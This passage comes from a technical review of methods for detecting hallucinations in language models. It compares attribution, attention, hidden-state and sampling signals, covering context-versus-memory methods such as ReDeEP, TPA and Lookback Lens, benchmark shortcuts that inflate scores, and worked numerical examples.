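Training a probe without conflicts doesn't seem to hurt its performance on them. On the conflict prompts, the AttriWiki probe had a higher macro-F1 than a probe trained on conflicts for Mistral (0.81 against 0.75), Llama (0.77 against 0.64) and Qwen (0.79 against 0.76). But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the AttriWiki probe also combines all layers and reads the first generated token, where the answer has already begun. The other probe uses one layer and stops at the last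 token of the prompt. The AttriWiki probe was also weaker on facts about companies and products, scoring 0.63 for Qwen where the conflict probe scored 0.76. Brink and colleagues attribute this to their training data, which had almost no facts about product ownership.

### Separate scores for context and memory

A long answer can draw on both the context and the model's memory. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) tested nine models on questions where the two agreed, and estimated that with larger contexts, about 70% of the knowledge in the responses came from the context and 30% from memory. Separate scores for each token can describe this mix, which a single label can't.

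*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) develops such scores for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system adds documents to the prompt. It treats attention heads as the route for context and feed-forward blocks as the store of memory.

For each head, the context score starts with the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most. If e is the average of those tokens' final-layer hidden states, and x is the final-layer state at the position being scored, then

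context score E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖)

This is the cosine between the two vectors, so it is high when the response resembles the text that the head attended to.

The memory score measures how much a feed-forward block changes the prediction. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state, as if the network ended there. Let q_before and q_after be the predictions that this gives just before and just after the block. Then

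memory score P = JSD(q_before, q_after)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. ReDeEP's hallucination score adds up the memory scores of selected blocks and subtracts the context scores of selected heads:

H = Σ αP − Σ βE

The positive coefficients α and β come from a regression on labeled responses.

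In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had higher average context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. Feed-forward blocks in later layers had higher memory scores on hallucinated responses. But when Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the passages that received the most attention during hallucinations, 77.5% were the relevant ones, which suggests that the model usually attended to the right text but failed to use it.

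Two tests checked for causation. One randomized the attention of 32 heads that tend to copy text, and the other multiplied the output of five late feed-forward blocks by ten. Both changes made truthful responses less likely, with a larger effect than the same changes to nearby components. This shows that the selected components matter for truthful responses, but a tenfold increase is far outside the normal range and doesn't reproduce an ordinary hallucination.

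The scores also measure less than their names suggest. A feed-forward block may change the prediction because it is processing a word that attention just brought in from the document, and ReDeEP would count this change as memory. Sun and colleagues call the scores intuitive proxies that may not be exact.

### Splitting one token's probability

*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that looking only at the conflict between documents and feed-forward blocks leaves out other parts of the network. Its method divides the probability of each generated token among seven sources: the question, the retrieved text, the earlier part of the response, the current token, the feed-forward blocks, the initial embedding and the final normalization step.

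Let Φ(h) be the probability that the output matrix assigns to the generated token when applied directly to a hidden state h. If h₀ is the initial embedding, mₗ the state after the attention heads of layer l, and hₗ the state after its feed-forward block, the contributions are

- initial embedding: Φ(h₀)
- attention in layer l: Φ(mₗ) − Φ(hₗ₋₁)
- feed-forward block in layer l: Φ(hₗ) − Φ(mₗ)
- final normalization: p − Φ(h_L)

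where p is the token's actual probability and h_L is the state after the last layer. The sum is exactly p, because every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

TPA still has to divide the attention contribution among parts of the prompt. It gives each head a share proportional to exp(z), where z is the amount the head adds to the token's logit, and then divides that share according to the head's attention weights.

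Take an invented network with one layer and two heads, in which Φ is 0.01 for the embedding, 0.41 after attention and 0.61 after the feed-forward block, and the final probability is 0.90. The contributions are 0.01, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.29. If the heads add 2 and 0 to the logit, their shares of the 0.40 are 88% and 12%, or 0.352 and 0.048. Suppose they distribute their attention as follows:

| | Retrieved text | Question | Earlier response | Current token |
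|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of head A | 80% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Attention of head B | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Contribution to the probability | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The retrieved text, for example, gets 0.352 × 0.8 + 0.048 × 0.2 = 0.29. The seven parts, including the feed-forward block, embedding and normalization, add up to 0.90.

An exact sum doesn't guarantee that each part is meaningful. If head B had lowered the logit by 1 instead of leaving it unchanged, it would still get about 5% of the attention contribution, as though it had helped. The normalization step's contribution is also partly a product of the method, because TPA reads intermediate states without normalizing them, so the last difference includes everything that normalization would have changed earlier.

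To detect hallucinations, Lu and colleagues average the seven contributions separately for each part of speech, because a large contribution from feed-forward blocks is normal for "the" but may be suspicious for a name. They then train an ensemble of decision trees on the resulting 126 averages. A small contribution from the retrieved text to nouns is a common warning sign, but other patterns vary by model. A large normalization contribution to numerals suggests hallucination in Llama-2-7B but a truthful response in Llama-2-13B. This makes the contributions hard to treat as a general explanation of how hallucinations arise, even if they help detect them.

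### Detection with retrieved documents

Both methods were developed for responses that people or other models had labeled as supported or unsupported by the documents. The table shows AUROC on RAGTruth, a large hand-labeled collection, and Dolly, which has only 100 examples. ReDeEP's figures are for the version that scores chunks of text.

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: TPA | Dolly: ReDeEP | Dolly: TPA |
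|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

TPA does better than ReDeEP on RAGTruth, though part of its advantage may come from its more flexible classifier rather than the seven-way split. On Dolly, ReDeEP leads in two of the three comparisons, but the small sample makes the differences unreliable. The Dolly figures used here for ReDeEP come from Sun and colleagues. Lu and colleagues list much lower ones, apparently because they copied correlation coefficients into the AUROC column.

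Separating context from memory added little on RAGTruth, where ReDeEP led the hidden-state classifier of Azaria and Mitchell by 0.02 to 0.04. On Dolly, that classifier was close to chance for two of the three models, and ReDeEP's lead was more than 0.2.

### When the retrieved text is wrong

Sun and colleagues restrict their method to accurate, relevant documents, and Lu and colleagues also assume that the documents contain the relevant information. Departing from an accurate document is usually a mistake, but when the document is false, the hallucination score can be higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

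Suppose again that the document wrongly gives Wendt's birthplace as Linz. Assume one head and one block, with α and β both set to 1. If the model copies "Linz", the context score might be 0.8 and the memory score 0.1, so H = −0.7. If it recalls "Graz" instead, the scores might be 0.3 and 0.5, so H = 0.2. The true answer, Graz, is therefore rated more likely to be a hallucination than the false one. That ranking is correct for detecting faithfulness errors but backwards for detecting factuality errors.

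When the context contains a false claim, models probably copy it more often than they answer from memory. All four models that Tighidet and colleagues tested in 2024 mostly repeated the planted falsehoods, although the prompts made copying easy by placing each false claim directly before an identical unfinished sentence. An operator who uses ReDeEP or TPA therefore needs to check the documents separately, since an answer with a low score may faithfully copy a false statement.

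The AttriWiki probe doesn't depend on this assumption in the same way, because its labels don't imply that either source is better. It could correctly output "context" for Linz and "memory" for Graz. But the label could serve as a warning only if someone already knew which source to trust.

### Neurons that may hold back copying

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a model repeat or resist a false statement when context and memory conflict. It studies entropy neurons, units in the last feed-forward block that affect how spread out the prediction is but barely change the ranking of tokens. These neurons write mostly in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero.

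A neuron that writes to a direction the output matrix ignores can still affect the prediction, because the final normalization rescales the whole hidden state. If a hidden state is (3, 0) and the output matrix ignores the second coordinate, rescaling it to length 1 gives (1, 0). If the neuron adds 4 to the ignored coordinate, the state becomes (3, 4), which rescales to (0.6, 0.8). All the logits shrink to 60% of their previous size, so the probabilities are more evenly spread but the tokens keep the same ranking.

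The researchers selected a few such neurons in each of five models, for instance 12 of the 8,192 in Phi-1.5. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and ran the conflict prompts again. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of other neurons. The table shows how often the answer's source changed, and how often answers that came from memory or matched neither source switched to the context. Averages for the random sets are in parentheses.

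| Model | Any change of source | Memory to context | Neither to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context and play a significant role in whether a model answers from context or memory. In every model, their effect was larger than that of at least 91% of the random sets of neurons, but it was small, changing the source for at most 1% of prompts. In four of the five models, the shift toward context came mainly from answers that had matched neither source. Only Mistral and, very slightly, Phi-1.5 switched from memory to context more often than with random neurons.

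A change in sharpness alone cannot explain a change of source, because the models always chose the most probable token, and sharpness never alters which token that is. Any change of source must therefore have come from the neurons' small remaining effect on the ranking, which would matter only when two tokens were nearly tied. How often the source changed also depended heavily on the replacement value. Setting Llama's neurons far above their average changed the source for 99.5% of prompts instead of 0.5%, but such an extreme intervention may simply have disrupted the output.

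## What each signal detects on its own

Tests only partly support using context signals to catch faithfulness errors and internal confidence to catch factuality errors. The rationale for this division is that context signals show how much an answer depends on the prompt.

### Attribution entropy in translation

*Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (Tang, Fomicheva and Specia, 2022) examines a Romanian-to-English model that sometimes produced fluent sentences unrelated to the source text. The researchers computed integrated-gradients scores for the source tokens at each output token, then took the entropy of those scores. If four source tokens have 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% of the total, the entropy is 0.59, while equal shares give 1.39. A translated word should depend mainly on one or two source words, so high entropy is a warning sign of hallucination.

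The average entropy was 3.91 for hallucinated translations and 3.51 for correct ones, with standard deviations of about 0.5. If both groups are normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.71. Entropy would probably do worse in practice, because this comparison leaves out the harder cases. Tang and colleagues had no labels for hallucination, so they compared translations that human raters scored below 25 out of 100 with those scored above 85. Sentence length could also explain some of the difference, since scores spread evenly over 33 tokens have an entropy of 3.50, and scores spread evenly over 50 tokens have an entropy of 3.91.

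A translation should take all its content from the source, so ignoring the source is nearly always a mistake. But a model that answers questions can be right using what it learned in training.

### Four signals on the same questions

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, compared input-side and internal signals directly. They gave six open models of 6.7 to 40 billion parameters trivia questions and questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces, with no supporting passage. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, a rule that agreed with the researchers' own judgment in 98 of 100 cases. They recorded four things at the first generated token:

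- the integrated-gradients score of each token in the question
- the softmax probabilities over the vocabulary
- attention scores in the last layer
- activations of the last layer's feed-forward block

The researchers expected hallucinations to have higher entropy in the attribution scores and the softmax probabilities. Attribution entropy was slightly higher for hallucinations on TriviaQA but lower on the three single-topic datasets. Softmax entropy was usually, but not always, slightly higher for hallucinations. They then trained a separate classifier on each signal, using the full set of values instead of the entropy. The table shows each classifier's AUROC on held-out questions. "All" refers to classifiers trained on the four datasets together.

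| Questions | Signal | OpenLLaMA 7B | OpenLLaMA 13B | OPT 6.7B | OPT 30B | Falcon 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Attribution | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| | Softmax | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| | Attention | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| | Activations | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Capitals | Attribution | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
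| | Softmax | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| | Attention | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| | Activations | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Founders | Attribution | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| | Softmax | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| | Attention | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| | Activations | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
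| Birthplaces | Attribution | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| | Softmax | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| | Attention | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| | Activations | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| All | Attribution | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| | Softmax | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| | Attention | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
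| | Activations | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Over the four separate datasets, the average AUROC is 0.48 for attribution, 0.65 for softmax probabilities, 0.71 for attention and about 0.73 for activations. The abstract gives 0.80 as the best result, but the highest figure in the table is 0.82. A classifier trained on all four signals did no better than the best classifiers trained on a single signal.

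The attribution result is less conclusive than it looks because at least 96% of responses began with a newline. The attribution scores therefore mostly measured what led the model to start a new line rather than to name a particular city. The activations at the same position could still contain information about the coming answer. Snyder and colleagues tried using later tokens and saw no meaningful improvement, so the newline may not fully explain the result. Some figures are also oddly low. The capitals test set had about 2,000 questions, so an AUROC of 0.34 is too far below 0.5 to be chance. Either the classifier learned a pattern that reversed on new questions, or something went wrong in training.

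These attribution scores cover only the question. A model asked where Clara Wendt was born has to use her name and the word "born" whether it recalls the correct answer, Graz, or guesses Vienna, so concentrated attribution doesn't separate the two cases. Diffuse attribution doesn't necessarily indicate an error either, because a trivia question may contain several useful clues. If the scores covered a supporting passage, diffuse attribution could mean that several sentences state the answer, or that none does. The near-chance results therefore don't show that attribution to a passage would fail to detect faithfulness errors.

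### Attention to the context

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied errors that models make when the prompt contains the correct facts. For every attention head, they computed

lookback ratio = A_context / (A_context + A_new)

where A_context is the average attention weight per context token and A_new is the average per token the model has already generated. Because both are averages, the ratio isn't simply the share of attention that goes to the context. If 100 context tokens receive 60% of the attention, they get 0.006 each. If 10 generated tokens receive the other 40%, they get 0.04 each. The ratio is then only 0.13.

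A logistic regression takes the ratios of all 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B, averaged over a stretch of text, and predicts whether the text is a hallucination. The researchers trained it on news summaries and document-based answers to questions, after GPT-4o had marked the unsupported passages. They used the same data to train a second classifier on hidden states from layer 28. The table shows AUROCs for stretches of text that were either entirely supported or entirely unsupported, and for windows of eight tokens, which could contain both kinds of text.

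| Classifier | Trained on | Marked stretches: same task | Marked stretches: other task | Windows: same task | Windows: other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Questions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states | Questions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| | Summaries | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

When responses are split into windows, hidden states detect faithfulness errors much better than lookback ratios on the training task, but lookback ratios do better on the other task. Chuang and colleagues attribute the drop in hidden-state performance on new tasks to overfitting. Surprisingly, the hidden-state score rises from 0.91 to 0.97 when the task gets harder. If neighboring windows from the same response were in both the training and test data, the classifier could have scored higher by recognizing the text.

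Each classifier also chose among eight candidate continuations while the model summarized articles from a dataset new to the classifiers. Using lookback ratios raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%, but using hidden states gave 47.5% to 48.9%. The attention signal seems to have the advantage because it generalizes better, not because hidden states lack information about faithfulness.

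### Sampling and types of hallucination

*The Map of Misbelief* tests the proposed division directly. It calls failures of stored knowledge "extrinsic" and answers that contradict or go beyond the input "intrinsic". One of its main detectors is semantic entropy, which is calculated by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. The entropy is about 0.69 if five of ten answers are Graz and five are Vienna, and zero if all ten are Vienna.

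The tests used six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Tests for extrinsic errors used questions about facts from Wikipedia and about things that don't exist. Tests for intrinsic errors used passages that lacked the answer, contradicted common knowledge or contradicted themselves. Semantic entropy was the best detector of extrinsic errors but generally failed on intrinsic ones. This may be because a model without the relevant knowledge guesses differently each time, while a misleading passage produces the same wrong answer repeatedly.

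Attention-based scores did better on intrinsic errors. They extend an existing method called RAUQ, which computes a confidence for each token:

cₜ = α · pₜ + (1 − α) · aₜ · cₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the token's probability, aₜ is an attention weight, and α is a constant between 0 and 1. A layer's uncertainty is the average of −ln cₜ over the answer. RAUQ sets aₜ to the attention one head gives to the preceding token, while the new version averages attention over all input tokens.

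For Qwen2.5-7B on self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 and perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens were, had 0.50. The version of RAUQ that averages over the input reached 0.72, but the original, which uses only the preceding token, reached 0.71, so attention to the input can't explain much of the improvement. α was also chosen to maximize the AUROC on these benchmarks, which favors both versions over methods with nothing to tune.

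Another possible explanation, based on the formula, is that the score partly measures the length of the answer. Attention weights sum to 1, so their average over a 200-token prompt is at most 0.005, and cₜ is close to α · pₜ. Suppose α is 0.2, every token has a probability of 0.9, and the first token's confidence equals its probability. A one-token answer then has an uncertainty of 0.11, and a ten-token answer has one of about 1.55.

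### Concentrated attention

In May 2026, van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, proposed measuring how concentrated each head's attention is, regardless of where it goes:

divergence = ln T − H

where T is the number of tokens the head can attend to and H is the entropy of its attention weights. The result is zero for evenly spread attention and ln T when all of it goes to one token. A logistic regression uses each head's average over the answer to predict correctness. These are its AUROCs:

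| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA, with context | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

On TriviaQA, the figures for Llama and Mistral are identical even in accuracy and calibration error, so one set may be a copying mistake.

Wrong answers more often had extremely concentrated attention, especially at names and numbers, rather than the spread-out attention one might expect from an uncertain model. Much of the signal is also present before the model answers. In one set of tests on TriviaQA, the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the answer, so the method must partly detect which questions are hard. Van Dijk trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset, so it's unclear whether the signal transfers to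 new tasks.

### Where the division breaks down

The good results on TriviaQA are a problem for the proposed division, because attention detects factuality errors there without any passage. Attention also did almost as well as activations in the tests by Snyder and colleagues. Attention weights are a signal about the context only when a method compares attention to the context with attention to other text, as the lookback ratio does.

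Conversely, hidden states can detect faithfulness errors. The broadest evidence is from *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 detectors on the same responses from four open models. The table compares results on RAGTruth, where the model writes from retrieved documents, with the average across eight question-answering datasets. The hidden-state classifier is the one Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023.

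| Model | Hidden states: RAGTruth | Questions | Perplexity: RAGTruth | Questions | Semantic entropy: RAGTruth | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

A hidden-state method ranked first on RAGTruth for every model, with AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.84, but no family of detectors was best everywhere. On news summaries from Llama-3.2-3B, checking whether sampled responses contradict each other reached 0.70, while the hidden-state classifier reached 0.57. Several of the question datasets include passages, so their average doesn't isolate factuality errors. The benchmark also leaves out Lookback Lens, ReDeEP, TPA and all deletion-based attribution, so it can't show whether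 hidden states beat context signals.

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) report a conflicting result on RAGTruth, where the same type of hidden-state classifier scored only 0.46 with Llama-3.3-70B. They tested only about 100 responses, and because they used RAGTruth's human labels, the model was probably processing text that other models had written, whereas Li and colleagues had each model write its own responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that no method exceeded 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table lists 0.78 for a method that compares activations across ten samples.

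The division fits sampling methods best, since they can only detect errors that vary from sample to sample. It fits trained classifiers poorly, because their training labels largely determine what they detect. A probe trained on faithfulness labels can detect faithfulness errors even if it uses the same hidden states as a probe for factual correctness.

### What can inflate a score

Labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Many studies decide whether an answer is correct by comparing its words with a reference answer. If the reference is "Graz" and the reply is "Clara Wendt was born in Graz, the capital of Styria", only one of the reply's ten words matches. The F1 score is 0.18, so a study with a strict threshold would label this correct reply a hallucination. A detector that only penalized long answers would appear to detect hallucinations. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025)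 finds that such labels systematically overstate performance, and that answer length alone can perform as well as complex detectors.

Answer length can be informative even with other labels. In van Dijk's TriviaQA test, which accepted any answer containing a reference answer, length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.36, so ranking shorter answers as more likely to be correct would give 0.64. Van Dijk calls this a weak reverse correlation and concludes that length doesn't explain the main result, but the classifier could still have combined length with other information. A better test would measure how much attention adds to a classifier that already uses length. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) similarly objects that earlier work on hidden states doesn't directly measure how much hidden states add to several kinds of output information combined.

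When a benchmark supplies the answers, their wording can create a different shortcut. According to Hussain and Kantarcioglu, HaluEval puts both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt, and a score based only on the wording of the answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's hidden-state probe scored 0.96 with the supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

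Combining datasets can also raise the AUROC without improving detection within any of them. Suppose a model gets 90% of one dataset right and 10% of another of the same size. A score that only identifies the dataset would have an AUROC of 0.90 over both, but 0.50 within each. *The Map of Misbelief* computes its overall results from pooled datasets. It also reports that one attention score clearly separated unanswerable questions from questions in other datasets, but was less useful within the dataset containing the unanswerable questions.

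### Confident errors

Both kinds of detector can miss the same error. In the earlier example, a model read that Wendt had studied in Vienna and gave Vienna as her birthplace. If it gave that answer with a probability of 0.95, nearly all repeated samples would be the same. The context signal would correctly show that the model used the passage, and the confidence signal would correctly show that it was sure, even though the answer was wrong.

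A model answering without a passage can be sure of a falsehood it learned in training. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that internal signals often miss such errors because the model's uncertainty is low and its answers are consistent. Detecting these errors requires outside evidence.

Models sometimes give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found this across models and datasets, and *HACK* (2025) calls it certainty misalignment. The term applies only when a model has the correct knowledge, gives a wrong answer to a natural prompt, and has a certainty above a set threshold. A probe might still find a trace of the correct answer in the hidden states, as in the Blaenavon example, though Orgad and colleagues found such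 repeated errors hard to detect.

Changing the prompt may expose some of these errors. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes cases where a model would answer reliably if it followed the right cue, but the context makes a competing cue more probable. Changing keywords in the prompt is particularly effective at detecting such errors, while uncertainty and hidden states are better for detecting errors from missing knowledge. But if the model learned a falsehood, it may give the same wrong answer however the prompt is worded.

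## Whether the gap between the two signals adds information

Disagreement between the two signals is sometimes a sign of error and sometimes harmless. If an airline changed its refund policy last month and the prompt contains the new version, a confident answer that doesn't depend on the prompt probably repeats the old policy. But the same pattern is harmless when a model names the capital of France from memory. To be useful in general, the gap has to give a detector information that the two signals don't already provide separately.

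### What a difference can add

Let g be an answer's measured reliance on the context, for instance the removal effect of the whole passage, and let c be internal confidence, for instance the output of a correctness probe. Both run from 0 to 1 after rescaling, and the gap is c − g. If a linear classifier already uses both signals, adding the gap as a third feature gives

a + w₁g + w₂c + w₃(c − g) = a + (w₁ − w₃)g + (w₂ + w₃)c

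The right-hand side is another linear classifier in g and c, so changing the weights on g and c can achieve anything that adding the gap could. The same is true of logistic regression, which only converts this sum into a probability. ReDeEP's hallucination score, which subtracts context scores from memory scores, is also a linear classifier of this kind.

The claim that the gap adds information must therefore be about something nonlinear. One candidate is the absolute gap |c − g|. Another is an interaction, which means that the effect of one signal on the risk of error depends on the level of the other. The usual way to include an interaction is to add the product cg. If each signal can only be high (1) or low (0), then

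|c − g| = c + g − 2cg

so adding the absolute gap to a classifier that has g and c is equivalent to adding their product. With intermediate values the two are no longer equivalent.

Replacing the two signals with their gap loses information, because the gap is zero whether g and c are both 0.9 or both 0.1. The gap also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. When the model read Clara Wendt's birthplace in the passage, the removal effect was 3.86 and the answer's probability was 0.95. The gap is about −0.02 if g is the removal effect divided by 4, but 0.47 if g is the removal effect divided by 8. A classifier with a separate weight for each signal can adjust for the units.

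### A strong interaction with a misleading gap

Suppose the passages are accurate and equal numbers of answers fall into four groups. These invented figures are the shares of answers that are wrong:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| High reliance on context | 5% | 15% |
| Low reliance on context | 10% | 60% |

When the signals disagree, 12.5% of the answers are wrong on average, compared with 32.5% when they agree. Flagging answers with a large gap would therefore pick out the ones more likely to be correct. The absolute gap has an AUROC of 0.36 for detecting errors.

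But the two signals interact strongly. Low reliance raises the error rate by 5 percentage points when confidence is high and by 45 points when confidence is low. Errors are concentrated in cases where both reliance and confidence are low, and a high value of either one is reassuring.

Even this interaction wouldn't improve the AUROC. Logistic regression on g and c without their product would predict error rates of 2%, 13%, 18% and 57% for the four groups, against true rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 60%. Each prediction is off by about 3 points, but the groups stay in the right order, so the two signals together have an AUROC of 0.80 with or without the product, compared with 0.72 for confidence alone and 0.68 for reliance alone. The product would help only someone who uses the predicted probabilities. If an operator withheld answers with a risk above 12%, the classifier without the product would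 wrongly withhold the confident answers with low reliance, whose true risk is 10%.

### When the passage is wrong

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) summarizes earlier work which found that models given a conflicting passage may rely on it selectively, hold to what they learned in training, or become unstable. Relying on a false passage leads to errors. The table adds invented rates for misleading passages and for an equal mix of both kinds.

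| Reliance | Confidence | Accurate passages | Misleading passages | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 5% | 90% | 47.5% |
| Low | High | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| High | Low | 15% | 85% | 50% |
| Low | Low | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Answers that the model copies confidently from a passage are the least likely to be wrong when the passage is accurate and the most likely to be wrong when it is misleading. A classifier trained only on accurate passages would therefore assign its lowest risk scores to confidently copied falsehoods, whether or not its inputs included the product of the two signals.

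With the equal mix, the interaction does affect the ranking. Logistic regression without the product term would estimate the risk of error at 63% for high reliance with low confidence and 47% when both are low, although the second group has more errors. Adding the product term corrects the order and raises the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.70. The error rate is still lower where the signals disagree (30%) than where they agree (about 54%), so a larger absolute gap does not indicate a higher risk of error.

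A passage can also mislead a model without being false. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) gave a model 160 questions that each required three linked facts, and supplied one of the intermediate facts as a hint. With retrieved passages in the prompt, the hint raised the paper's measure of confident hallucination from 0.613 to 0.656. Without passages, it lowered the measure from 0.594 to 0.534. The paper's explanation is that the passages contain plausible material for the two missing steps, so the model commits to a chain that is only partly right. This interaction in the model's behavior suggests that confidence means different things with and without a passage, but it doesn't show that a detector could exploit the difference.

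### Using attribution to choose hidden states

Some detectors already combine attribution with internal signals, though none of them subtracts one from the other. *LAFaCT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to choose which tokens' hidden states the detector reads, because reading only the last token can miss an error in the middle of a long response, and averaging over every token dilutes the error's signal.

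The method first trains a small network to predict from the last token's hidden state, at a middle layer, whether the response is factual. It then attributes this prediction to the embeddings of the response's tokens with DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input, here a row of padding tokens. It normalizes the scores to add up to 1 and keeps the highest-scoring tokens that together account for 80% of the total. A second network processes the hidden states of those tokens in order and produces a summary vector. The method classifies the response as a hallucination if this vector is closer to those of known hallucinations than to those of factual responses.

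On Llama-2-7B, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.863 across five question-answering datasets, compared with 0.832 for the best of the other detectors. The ablation below keeps the second network and changes only how the tokens are chosen.

| Hidden states read | TruthfulQA: Llama-2 | Llama-3 | GSM8K: Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.820 | 0.801 | 0.835 | 0.843 |
| Last token | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.821 | 0.836 |
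| Tokens most important to the meaning | 0.850 | 0.854 | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| Chosen by integrated gradients | 0.865 | 0.880 | 0.872 | 0.891 |
| Chosen by DeepLIFT | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.871 | 0.893 |

Attribution helps, since DeepLIFT beats the best selection without attribution by about 0.03 in every column. But the gain can't come from a gap between the two signals, because the experiment doesn't measure reliance on the context. The attribution scores show which words of the response affect the first network's estimate that the response is factual. When Wang and colleagues included the prompt's tokens, the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.05, and they concluded that prompt tokens act as noise. This doesn't show that context reliance is useless for detection, because the scores still explained the factuality estimate rather than the answer.

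Better word selection also can't help a detector when the hidden states contain no sign of an error. In one failure, a model answered that Stegosaurus and Tyrannosaurus lived closer together in time than Tyrannosaurus and humans. The method selected the relevant words but accepted the answer, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model's firm belief in a common misconception.

Performance also dropped on unfamiliar data. The method averaged an AUROC of 0.737 when trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth. The next best method, SAR, which uses token probabilities and needs no training, averaged 0.695. SAR's AUROC on medical questions is 0.72 in this comparison but 0.63 in the main results, a difference that training can't explain. If the lower figure is correct, the true margin is larger.

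### Multiplying two uncertainties

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RePPL*, combine a signal from the prompt with one from the output. (They are not the Huang and colleagues of the hallucination survey.) Their method samples ten answers to each question and records how much attention each prompt token receives, averaged over all heads, layers and answer tokens. For prompt token i, it divides the standard deviation of this attention across the ten samples by its mean to get rᵢ. With the recommended settings, the first uncertainty is

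A = average of ln(1 + rᵢ) over the prompt tokens

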